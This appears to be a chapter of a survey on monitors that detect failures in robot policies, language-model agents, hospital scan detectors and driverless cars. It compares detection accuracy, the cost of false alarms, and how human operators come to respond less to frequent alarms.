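FailBench tests verdicts on finished attempts, but a monitor on a working robot has to judge an attempt still under way, when slow progress and failure can look alike. Sentinel, the pair of monitors that Agia tested, uses a statistical check for erratic movement and a VLM to check for a lack of progress.

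The statistical check compares successive plans where they overlap. If the policy predicts 16 movements and carries out 8, for example, the last 8 of the old plan overlap with the first 8 of the new one. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would cause false alarms, because a policy may have two equally good ways round an obstacle and choose between them at random. The check therefore samples many plans each time and measures the distance D between the two sets. If the policy replans every k steps, the score after j replannings is

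η = Σ D(π̄ᵢₖ, π̃₍ᵢ₊₁₎ₖ), for i from 0 to j − 1

Here π̄ is the distribution of old plans over the shared moments, and π̃ is the distribution of new ones. Adding up the distances lets the check detect a robot that jitters slightly throughout a trial. The check raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful trials, 50 in each simulated task and 10 in the real one. This should keep false alarms to about 5% in similar trials, though ten trials are too few to set the limit precisely. Failed trials tend to run until time is up, while successful ones can end early, so a running total may partly measure how long the trial has lasted.

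The VLM, usually GPT-4o, receives the video so far, a detailed description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write its own questions about what the robot and the objects are doing, answer them, assess progress and conclude with "ok" or "failure". It needs the earlier frames, because GPT-4o flagged every trial, including the successful ones, when it received only the latest image.

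| Test | Statistical check | VLM | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated): recall | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Closing a box: false alarms | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real): recall | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Pushing a chair: false alarms | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The VLM helped little in the box test, where it raised recall by one percentage point and false alarms by seven. Most failures in that test were erratic, so the statistical check had already caught them. The VLM was much more useful in simulated tests in which the robots mostly failed without behaving erratically, for instance by letting go of a cloth before it reached the object they were supposed to cover. The statistical check caught 44% of those failures, and adding the VLM raised this to 93%, again with about seven points more false alarms. The chair test had only ten failures and ten successes, so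 one trial changes a rate by ten points.

In the box test, the VLM raised its alarms late, an average of 21 seconds into trials limited to 24 seconds. Agia ran the monitors on recordings, and GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to reply, so on a live robot many of those alarms would have arrived after the trial ended. Agia argues that a lack of progress rarely needs an urgent response, which is reasonable for a stalled arm but less so for one that is smoothly carrying a full cup to the wrong place.

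### Detectors that use the policy's internal state

A rival approach uses a small detector instead of a general model. While a robot policy computes its next movement, its network produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the detector can learn which patterns of them precede failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes such a detector for VLA models. The detector is trained on successful and failed trials, produces one failure score, and can be used on tasks outside its training data.

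Labeling a whole trial a "failure" is misleading, because most of the movements before the mistake may have been fine. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* with two rules for training a failure detector. The detector's highest score in a failed trial must exceed its highest score in a successful one by a set margin, and within a failed trial, scores after the sharpest rise must on average exceed those before it. The detector thus learns roughly when things went wrong without anyone marking the moment. They trained it on 210 simulated trials or 72 real ones, which took about five minutes.

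On simulated tasks it wasn't trained on, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 with the policy OpenVLA, 0.89 with π0 and 0.71 with π0.5. The better version of *SAFE* scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.64 in the same tests. On a real robot arm, the newer detector scored 0.91 and 0.97 on two unfamiliar tasks, with 40 trials each. These scores are averages over alarm thresholds set to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% or 25% of successful trials, which would interrupt a working robot often.

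Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, removed the need for failed trials. They fitted a linear formula that estimates from π0.5's activations how much of the task remains. At time t in a successful demonstration of length T, the correct value is 1 − t/T. During a new trial, the monitor subtracts from its estimate the share remaining at that time in an average successful trial, and raises an alarm if the robot has fallen too far behind. It might therefore miss a robot that does the wrong thing without falling behind.

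Their measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The probe scored 0.909 on 600 simulated trials and 0.900 on tasks left out of its training. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught 64% of failures by the end of the trial, while the two versions of *SAFE* caught 72% and 77%.

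The results on a real arm are less clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe averaged an AUROC of 0.78 at judging moment by moment whether a trial had already failed, the highest of any method they tested. But the plain average of the six task scores they list is 0.72, below the 0.76 of a detector that measures how unfamiliar the activations are. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, far worse than chance, but it scored 0.84 when they left that task out of the training. With only 20 trials per task, such swings are unsurprising. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilling a few beans may barely change the policy's activations.

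### Comparisons with a VLM on the same trials

Two of these studies also tested a VLM-based monitor on the same simulated trials. The two accuracy measures in the table are not comparable.

| Policy and measure | Monitor | Accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, balanced accuracy | Park and colleagues' detector | 0.843 | 0.001 s |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 0.712 | 2.3 s |
| π0.5, AUROC | Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.00003 s |
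| | *SAFE*, better version | 0.930 | 0.0001 s |
| | Robometer, no extra training | 0.779 | 0.55 s |
| | Robometer, trained on these tasks | 0.922 | 0.55 s |

The detector is much faster than Qwen because it uses activations that the robot has to compute anyway, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain. Park and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if Qwen saw a failure in any single frame, a rule that turns occasional errors into frequent false alarms. They also calibrated their detector's threshold on successful trials but used Qwen's verdicts without calibration. The detector had trained on 210 trials from this robot, while Qwen had seen none.

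Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter VLM-based model trained on videos of robots succeeding and failing, so it is not a pure generalist either. Its improvement from 0.779 to 0.922 shows that extra training can help a great deal on familiar tasks, which is compatible with the losses FailBench measured on unfamiliar data. Neither comparison included a large general model such as Gemini or GPT.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also fitted their progress formula to the activations of PaliGemma, the general VLM inside π0.5, before any robot training. The formula scored 0.88 with PaliGemma and 0.93 with π0.5 in the same comparison. A general model therefore already contains much of the information needed to follow a task's progress, and a quick formula can extract it without the model writing an answer.

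Sentinel's statistical check did badly in both studies. It scored 0.48 in the probe study's simulated trials, and its balanced accuracy in the other study ranged from 0.49 to 0.67. Agia had tested it on policies trained for one task each, and larger VLA models may more often fail without moving erratically. Park and colleagues also had to adapt the check for OpenVLA, which predicts one movement at a time and so produces no overlapping plans. Neither study paired the check with a VLM, which Sentinel uses to detect failures without erratic movement.

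If a robot's developers have access to its network and can record a few hundred trials, a small internal detector looks like the better first monitor. But the detector works only with the policy it was trained on, so the developers must train a new one if they change the policy. A VLM needs only a camera and a description of the task, so it can monitor a robot from another manufacturer on its first day. It may also catch semantic failures that a policy's activations don't reveal, such as correctly placing the wrong object, but none of these studies measured those failures separately.

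### What a recording leaves out

In a recorded trial, the monitor's output can't affect the robot, so recordings can't show whether an alarm would have changed the outcome. An alarm raised while a cup is slipping counts the same toward recall as one raised after the cup has broken, so some studies also report timing. The progress probe's alarms came on average 60% of the way through a failed trial. Park and colleagues' detector usually raised its alarm slightly before the failure began, as judged by GPT-5.2 from the full video. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2's timing in 91% of their ratings.

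Even an early alarm helps only if the robot can respond with a better action, and Li and colleagues found that pairing a perfect detector with a simple retry barely improved success. Recordings also don't show what harm an unnecessary stop would do, or how the monitor would perform in new situations its interventions create, such as when the arm has backed away with the object half out of its grip.

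Park and colleagues also ran one test in simulation instead of on recordings, though it involved no alarms. Before each move, π0 proposed several short sequences of movements, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. Its success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

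## Replay experiments on whether an alarm is worth acting on

In a simulator, unlike in a recording, researchers can return to the moment of an alarm and run the task forward again with a different response. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues did this with two VLA models that control a robot arm, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The monitors they tested used only the robot's movements, its planned actions or its internal state. None was a generalist model, so the results concern whether an alarm is worth acting on, not how well a general model detects failures.

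### Running the same moment forward several ways

The researchers ran 1,562 simulated episodes, of which 262 failed, all by reaching the limit of 220 steps. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then resumed episodes from 10,083 of these saved states, running each to its end several times under different responses, which produced 128,340 branches.

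In some branches, the policy continued. In others, the arm followed a fixed recovery script: it paused, lowered and opened the gripper if its last command had been to close it, backed away, and returned control to the policy. Because the arm's movements included small random disturbances, repeated runs from the same moment could end differently. The researchers calculated the penalty for a third response, stopping and restarting the task, instead of simulating it.

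In these experiments, a moment counts as recoverable if at least one available response has an estimated chance of 50% or more of completing the task in the time left. The *recoverability horizon* is the last recoverable moment in an episode. It depends on the responses available, so a better recovery method can move it later.

On the main set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes. Only 14 of those failures had a recoverable moment if the policy continued. When the scripted recovery was also available, 34 had one, and the median horizon moved from step 44 to step 64. In the other 32 failures, neither response would have been likely to work at any saved moment.

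The script could also make things worse. With two deliberately weakened versions of the policy, it reduced the number of failures that had a recoverable moment from 50 to 43 out of 51, and from 51 to 41 out of 87. This may be because the script uses up time and can make the robot drop something it was holding properly.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even when stopping is possible, it may not be worthwhile. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate f* at which stopping and resetting after every alarm costs the same as having no monitor:

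f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d · c · (T_f − t_d)] / [Δ + C]

- p is the base rate of failure without a monitor.
- d is the monitor's recall.
- T_f − t_d is the number of steps saved by stopping a failed attempt at step t_d instead of letting it run to step T_f, and c is the cost of one step.
- Δ + C is the cost of a needless reset. C is the average cost of completing the task from a fresh start, including any retries. Δ is the cost of the reset itself, minus the cost of the steps that the interrupted attempt still needed.

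All losses are in units of one reset. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so catching it early saves only time. A false alarm adds an unnecessary reset and throws away an attempt that would have succeeded.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 100 fail. A success takes 100 steps, a failure takes 200, and 1,000 steps are equivalent to one reset. A detector that raised the alarm at the start of every failure would save 0.2 resets per failure, or 20 in total. A false alarm halfway through a successful attempt adds 1 for the reset and about 0.23 for completing the task afresh, minus the 0.05 needed to finish the first attempt, for a total of 1.18. The savings would therefore offset about 17 false alarms among the 900 successes, a rate of 1.9%. If the detector caught only 80 of the failures, and only at step 100, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.75%.

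Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even if a detector caught every failure instantly, acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate was at most 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. One of the real monitors they tested raised an alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for a while. With OpenVLA-OFT, it caught 88% of failures, but at step 133 on average, so its false-alarm rate could be at most 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, and acting on its alarms raised the average cost of completing a task by 28%.

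### Good detection scores and costly alarms

The researchers then compared this cost test with five standard measures of how accurately and how early a monitor detects failures. Applying the five measures to 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set gave 75 results. In 61 of them, the monitor was clearly better than that measure's reference level. On the cost test, acting on the alarms was not clearly better than ignoring them in any of the 15 combinations.

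The 75 verdicts overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 75 independent tests. Some of the standard scores were also inflated because every failure ran to the time limit. A "monitor" that only counted how long an episode had lasted could separate failures from successes perfectly by the end, but that was too late to be useful.

When an alarm triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but the cost with the monitor was still not clearly lower than without it. The researchers also chose each alarm threshold to minimise cost. In five of eight cases, the monitor then raised no alarms on the test episodes.

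The exceptions came from the weakened policies, which failed much more often. A detector modelled on *SAFE* lowered the cost in three of six tests on these policies, and lowered it most where 34% of attempts failed.

These results come from simulation, with one fixed recovery script and assumed penalties. The finding is fairly robust to the size of the time penalty, since the slow-hand monitor still did worse in the comparison with OpenVLA-OFT when the researchers multiplied the penalty for each step by five.

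### Monitors with false-alarm rates of 5% to 20%

The general models in the driving and robot tests mostly had false-alarm rates of 5% to 20%, and some were far higher. In the worked example above, a detector that caught every failure immediately but had a 5% false-alarm rate would be worth using only if the robot failed in at least 27% of attempts. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the robot would have to fail in at least 57%. At 20%, the detector would not be worth using at any failure rate, because each false alarm on an unreliable robot discards a success that may take many attempts to repeat.

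A monitor's value can also fall as the robot improves. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a controlled tray task in which further training reduced the number of failures, but a fixed visual judge missed a larger share of the remaining ones, so both p and d in the formula fell.

At the error rates measured so far, an alarm from a generalist model is a poor reason to reset a robot that mostly works and whose failures only waste time. This conclusion changes if failures cause damage or if the response to an alarm is milder than a reset.

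### When failure means injury or damage

In the worked example, suppose each failure also does damage equivalent to ten resets, and the perfect detector's alarm prevents that damage. Each real alarm then saves 10.2 resets instead of 0.2. A needless reset also loses more, about 2.3 resets, because the fresh attempt might cause damage too. The break-even false-alarm rate rises from 1.9% to 49%. A monitor with a 20% false-alarm rate would then be well worth having, provided its alarms arrived before the damage.

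People already accept this tradeoff for other hazards. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* argues that warnings are useful only to people for whom a missed alert is worse than a false one, and that most of them should want alerts for shaking well below the level that causes damage.

Driving failures are much rarer than the robot's. Adejumo and colleagues' monitor would raise roughly 1,550 false alarms for every real one, as calculated earlier, so acting on its alarms makes sense only if preventing one failure does more good than 1,550 needless responses do harm. Even when the failure is a fatal crash, that depends on how safe the response is. Slowing down slightly would probably be worthwhile. But if the response is an emergency stop, and one needless stop in 1,000 causes an equally bad crash, acting on the alarms would cause about one and a half crashes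 for every one it prevented.

### Interventions that disrupt working agents

Similar experiments with language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, show how much damage a needless intervention can do. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail, and its predictions were very good (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's input.

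On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38% or less. They barely affected another agent, GLM-4.7. All the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer and abandoned it.

If r is the share of failures that intervention rescues and q is the share of successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by p·r − (1 − p)·q. Intervention therefore helps only if

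p > q / (r + q)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention turned 12% of one agent's failures into successes and 56% of its successes into failures, so it could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the full test showed a gain of 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that perfect failure prediction would raise success on the document questions by only 4 to 8 points, because the agents often failed even after a correctly targeted intervention.

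Predicting a failure also doesn't show whether anything can be done about it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed household tasks in a text-based simulator and tried three actions from the same moment: continuing, handing over to an expert and giving up. Among moments with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. Making the predicted probability more accurate doesn't distinguish these cases, because failure is likely in both.

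In 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the outcomes of the different actions handed over to the stronger model, GPT-5.4, in 35% of episodes, and the agents succeeded in 45%. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over in 48%, and the agents succeeded in only 37%. Training a monitor this way requires replays, which are easy to produce in a simulator but mostly impossible on a road.

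A monitor with a high false-alarm rate can still be useful if each false alarm destroys little work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped programming agents that seemed likely to fail and restarted them, with a threshold set to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. When the new run could reuse code edits from the old one, 8.8% of the wrongly stopped runs ended in failure, and overall success rose from 66.6% without a monitor to 71.8%. When the agent started from nothing, 27.5% of the wrongly stopped runs ended in failure, and overall success was almost unchanged at 66.8%. Restarting with the old edits used 44% more computation than a single run. The approach suits software because a program can save and restore its work, whereas a robot can't undo dropping a glass.

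### A generalist that intervenes gently

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) tested a real generalist that both monitored a robot and intervened when needed. GPT-6 Astra supervised Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA model, in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. By default, it let the robot carry on. If progress stalled or the robot chose the wrong object, GPT-6 Astra usually reworded the instruction first, and it took over the arm briefly only if that didn't work. In one scene, the robot had to fetch a tool for peeling a cucumber and picked up a knife. GPT-6 Astra told it to fetch the green-handled peeler, and when the robot brought the knife anyway, it guided the gripper to the peeler.

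The robot succeeded in 115 of 200 scenes alone and in 141 with GPT-6 Astra supervising. Under supervision, it succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 it had solved. GPT-6 Astra intervened in about 20% of the scenes that the robot could solve alone. This false-alarm rate would have been far too high if each alarm had triggered a reset, but it was tolerable here because the robot often failed without supervision and many of the interventions were mild.

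Chance explains part of both the recovered failures and the lost successes. The researchers also ran the robot without the general model, repeating the original instruction at regular intervals. This run solved 17 of the 85 scenes that had originally failed, and it also failed all 11 scenes that went from success to failure under supervision. But it solved only 113 scenes in total, compared with 141 under supervision, so most of the gain probably came from the supervision.

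The result might not carry over to a better robot. Shen and colleagues calculate that if a robot succeeded 95% of the time without supervision, supervision with the same rescue rate would have to preserve about 98% of its successes to break even. In this experiment it preserved 90%, which would lower a 95% success rate to about 88%.

General models have also helped physical robots that fail often. *ReCoVLA* (2026) combines separate recovery policies with a VLM that diagnoses failures. On a real robot arm, this raised the average from 0.27 to 0.62 on one measure and from 0.40 to 0.75 on another.

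### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Calling a person in response to an alarm is more harmful than it looks if people stop paying attention as a result. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the *cry wolf phenomenon*, in which people who experience frequent false alarms respond more slowly and less often.

The clearest figures come from hospitals. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms were false and intensive-care nurses faced 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a children's hospital study in which fewer than 1% of bedside alarms required action and nurses took more than ten minutes on average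 to respond. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses silenced, ignored, switched off or were slow to answer 61% of alarms before training and 53% afterwards.

These are observations of busy wards, so they don't prove that false alarms caused the slow responses. Some nurses may also have judged correctly that an alarm could wait. Experiments with drivers have had mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings once some were false, whether or not most were reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less with systems that raised more false alarms, but others found little difference. One found an advantage, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

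If operators do stop responding, d in the break-even formula falls, because a failure counts as caught only if somebody acts on the alarm. For example, if a monitor raises an alarm for 80% of failures but its operator acts on only half of those alarms, d falls from 80% to 40% and the monitor's benefit halves.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests describing volcano alerts as signs of raised risk instead of predictions of an eruption, since people lose confidence fastest in predictions that seem to fail. A generalist monitor could describe its alarms this way too and add a reason, such as "the traffic lights ahead may be cargo", which an operator could check against the camera image in seconds.

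## Observation of deployed systems in hospitals and driverless cars

Researchers have used general language models to check narrow medical systems on hundreds of thousands of real hospital cases. The language model reads a radiologist's report on each image, and a program then compares the report's content with the medical system's finding. Unlike the monitors tested on robots and driving clips, the language model is not given the image that the narrow system analysed.

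### Checking a scan reader against the radiologist's report

The specialist in these studies is a commercial detector that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. It flags suspicious scans so that a radiologist can read them sooner. A radiologist still reads every scan and writes a report, and the language model works out from the report whether the radiologist found a bleed. A flagged scan whose report describes no bleed counts as a false positive, and an unflagged scan whose report describes a bleed counts as a miss.

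Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to check a brain-bleed detector made by Aidoc. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the detector processed 332,809 scans from 37 American radiology practices and flagged 13,569 of them, about 4%. Radiologists then reviewed 200 randomly chosen cases to test the language model. The language model was right in every case where it had read the report as describing a bleed and in 98.8% of the cases where it had found no bleed. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, add that all 200 cases came from flagged scans and that the language model misread only one report.

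The study also found that the odds of the detector's flag being false were about seven times as high if the scan came from a Philips machine. If a third of the flags on other machines were false, for example, about 78% of those on Philips machines would be. Image distortions, called artifacts, raised the odds nearly fourfold. The odds were much lower if the scan showed brain tissue squeezed or pushed to one side, which a large bleed can cause. A hospital can act on these patterns, for instance by checking how the detector handles one type of scanner, even if no single alarm changes a patient's treatment.

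The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of the 200 cases. About 125 of the flagged scans showed a bleed, so about 62% of the detector's flags were correct. The original radiologists, who had the detector's help, reported about 117 of those bleeds and missed eight. They reported no bleed in any of the roughly 75 scans the detector had flagged wrongly.

In those eight cases the detector was right and the report was wrong, so an automatic comparison would count the radiologist's mistake as the detector's error. The same comparison could also help patients by identifying scans for a radiologist to check again. The detector and the report disagreed in about 83 of the 200 cases, and if the sample is typical, a second look at such scans would find a missed bleed in about one in ten. For the driving monitors, only one alarm in hundreds would be real.

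### One language model or several

Flanders and colleagues ran a similar check on 29,766 scans from 14 hospitals. A detector made by Viz.ai flagged 4.9% of the scans. GPT-4o and eight open language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, read the summary at the end of each scan's report. A scan counted as showing a bleed if at least four of the eight open models found one in the summary.

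Two single models did better than the group of eight in a comparison with human readers, although Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group is more reliable than a single model. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the summaries and set aside 236 as ambiguous or incomplete. On the remaining 1,490, the largest Llama model agreed with the radiologists 79% of the time, GPT-4o 78% and the group 65%. The group recognised 88% of the bleeds described, but it also reported a bleed in 63% of the summaries that described none. The smallest model was right 51% of the time, and the rule of four votes out of eight probably contributed to the group's errors by letting several weak models outvote the strong ones.

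The researchers base their conclusion on how strongly each set of labels correlated with the detector. The correlation coefficient was 0.57 for all nine models together and 0.52 for GPT-4o alone. However, labels that agree more with the detector aren't necessarily more accurate, because mistakes they share with it also raise the correlation. This matters because the purpose of the exercise is to find the detector's mistakes.

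The choice of language model also changes how good the detector appears to be:

| Source of the labels | Detector's apparent precision | Detector's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 59% | 51% |
| The three best models | 62% | 53% |
| All nine models, at least five agreeing | 71% | 50% |
| Eight open models, at least four agreeing | 74% | 46% |

The detector's output was identical in all four rows. A hospital that replaced its language model could therefore see the detector's measured precision jump by 15 points even though the detector had not changed. This is awkward because a main reason to monitor a detector is to notice gradual changes in its performance, for example after the hospital installs a new scanner.

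The language models scored worse than those in Rohren and colleagues' study, but the tests were very different. Flanders and colleagues reviewed every case in which the group of models disagreed with the detector and only a few of the others, so their sample overrepresented the language models' mistakes. Their prompt also asked about "intracranial" bleeding without explaining which areas that includes, and the models often counted scalp bruises. Rohren and colleagues had developed their prompt on a set of reports beforehand.

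### A detector that missed more bleeds than its clearance figures suggest

Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues at Emory University used GPT-4o to evaluate a year of results from a commercial detector of bleeds on scans (*Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*). After they excluded uncertain cases and bleeding after surgery, 48,208 scans remained, of which 3,136 were labelled as showing a bleed. The detector caught 81.5% of the bleeds and correctly found no bleed on 97.4% of the other scans. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the detector, the corresponding figures were 93.6% and 92.3%.

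Chavoshi and colleagues call the detector's performance on these scans worse than the clearance figures. It did miss more bleeds, about 580 compared with about 200 at the clearance rates, but it raised fewer false alarms, about 1,170 compared with about 3,470. The detector may have had a stricter threshold for raising an alarm than in the regulatory test, or it may have met a different mix of patients.

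Some of the 580 misses may also be GPT-4o's mistakes. In a test on 100 reports, it correctly recognised 97% of those without a bleed. If it misread 1% of the roughly 45,000 bleed-free reports in the full set, it would have added about 450 bleeds that didn't exist. The detector would rightly have flagged almost none of these, so nearly all would count as misses. Monitors of driverless cars have the same problem, because failures are rare there too.

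Many of the misses were probably real, though, because the detector did worst on the bleeds that are hardest to see. It caught 95.9% of bleeds more than 10 millimetres across but only 75.2% of small ones, and 86.8% of fresh bleeds but only 66.8% of old ones.

### What the language model borrows from the radiologist

A language model can find a detector's mistakes in this way even if it can't interpret scans. It only needs enough medical vocabulary to understand what an expert wrote, and language models are good at that.

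The language model also doesn't have to respond quickly. In Flanders and colleagues' system, a script collects new reports once a day, so even the 47 seconds that one of the driving monitors needed would be acceptable. The drawback is that the verdict arrives after a radiologist has read the scan.

The method also needs an expert to examine every case. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, point out that the quality control itself is still manual, however good the software that reads the reports. Hospitals can do this because radiologists read the scans anyway. The method doesn't transfer to driverless cars, because no expert writes a report on every junction a car crosses.

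The method's main weakness is that the radiologist's opinion may not be independent. In the 14-hospital study, radiologists could see the detector's result while they dictated their reports. If the absence of a flag makes a radiologist look less carefully, both may miss the same bleed, and the language model then finds only agreement. Suppose the detector misses 100 bleeds. A radiologist working independently might miss 5 of them, leaving 95 disagreements. If trust in the detector raised this to 30, only 70 disagreements would remain, and the detector would look more accurate than it would have with an independent radiologist.

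Rohren and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists rarely accept the detector's false positives, since they rejected all of the roughly 75 false flags in the sample. But the sample contained no unflagged scans, so it can't show how often the detector and the radiologist both missed the same bleed. To measure that, a hospital would need to have radiologists read a random selection of all its scans without having seen the detector's output, or to use later evidence such as follow-up scans. None of the three studies reports such a check.

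### Checking the detector with other scan readers

Fang and colleagues built a monitor for AI bleed detectors that works without the radiologist's input. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model consists of five neural networks that they trained to detect bleeds on 18,370 publicly available scans. The networks examine the same scan as the detector and return their results while the radiologist is still working on it. Hospitals can't inspect the inside of commercial detectors, and the monitor doesn't need them to. If the detector reports a bleed and no more than two of the five networks agree, the monitor warns the radiologist to be less confident in the result. If the detector reports no bleed, the monitor gives this warning only when all five networks report one.

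Fang and colleagues tested these networks on an FDA-cleared detector, using 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a bleed. The networks are also specialists, so the results show what a hospital gains or loses by using similar systems instead of a generalist.

| | All five networks agree with the detector | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Detector wrong | 138 | 454 |

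At least one of the five networks disagreed with the detector on 77% of its mistakes, but also on 36% of its correct answers. On the other 138 mistakes, all five gave the same wrong answer as the detector. The totals imply that 117 of these were real bleeds that all six systems missed. The shared mistakes mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding.

Independent errors would almost never produce this pattern. Even if each network were wrong on 30% of the scans that the detector got wrong, all five would be wrong together on only one or two of them. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous wrong answers could give doctors false confidence. A language model that read the reports might find these 138 mistakes, unless the radiologist had made them too.

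The usefulness of the monitor's warnings also depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues estimated the effect of having radiologists review every case with a warning, assuming they would always correct the detector's mistakes. When the detector had reported no bleed and 30% of patients had one, the reviews improved accuracy by 3.4%, with unnecessary reviews in 1.1% of cases. When only 5% of patients had a bleed, the improvement shrank to 0.41%, while unnecessary reviews rose to 1.4%. When the detector had reported a bleed, the improvement instead grew from 4.7% to 38% as bleeds became rarer, because more of the detector's positive results were wrong. A hospital where bleeds are rare would therefore gain most from checking the positive results.

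### How Waymo uses a general model

Waymo's robotaxis already carry a vision-language model (VLM) with broad knowledge, but it supplies input to the driving system instead of monitoring it. Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a fast component that combines camera, laser and radar data to locate objects, and a VLM that works alongside it, interpreting unusual scenes more slowly. Waymo trained the VLM using Google's general model Gemini and then tuned it on its own driving data. Another network combines the outputs of both components, predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path.

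Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Even if the lanes beside it are physically clear, the VLM can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. The truck carrying traffic lights posed a similar problem.

Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* adds the example of a police officer directing traffic at a crash. It describes the VLM's contributions as "hints", because VLMs are too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that a VLM can take an unpredictable amount of time to answer and may misjudge where objects are, overlook them or report ones that don't exist. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that milliseconds matter when something appears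 from behind a parked car.

Waymo has a separate monitor, which it calls the validation layer. This checks every path that the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. It resembles the checker in a doer/checker design. Waymo describes it as AI-based and says that it draws on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, whereas safety engineers usually have a small, verified program in mind for the checker.

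Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but according to the December post, the network that plans the path also produces signals used to validate it. If that network failed to detect a closed lane, the validation layer might approve a path through it. Waymo hasn't published enough detail to show how much the layer relies on these signals.

The company also has a system called the Critic, which looks for poor driving in records from the road and from simulation. Engineers use its findings to decide what to fix and to produce new training examples. Like the language model that reads hospital reports, the Critic works after the event and has no deadline. It can also use records of what happened next, but it has no expert's account of each trip to compare with the car's behaviour.

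Waymo adapted both its driving system, called the Driver, and the Critic that evaluates it from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver might end up evaluating itself. Even the Critic's evaluations may not be fully independent, because a gap in the foundation model could lead both systems to accept the same mistake.

Waymo's cars provide only indirect evidence about generalist monitors. Their vision-language model has broad knowledge but is not described as able to stop the car. The validation layer can block a path, but it checks the path against limits and laws rather than applying broad knowledge.

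### Failures in regulators' records

Regulators' documents describe some failures that got past whatever checks the cars had. None of the documents discussed here mentions the VLM, the validation layer or the Critic, so they can't show whether any of these failed. But several describe what the car had recognised before the failure, which indicates what kind of monitor might have helped.

In Atlanta, a Waymo driverless car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo later recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could stop for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in itself, attributes the fault to a software update that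 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses, and after the update the software in some cars classified them as being in the bus's way and moved them on. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025.

These cars had detected the bus and stopped for it, so a better bus detector would not have helped. Their software then wrongly inferred that a bus with its stop arm out was waiting for the car to move. Most people who know what the stop arm is for would reject that inference. A broad-knowledge model might too, but nobody has published a test of one on these incidents.

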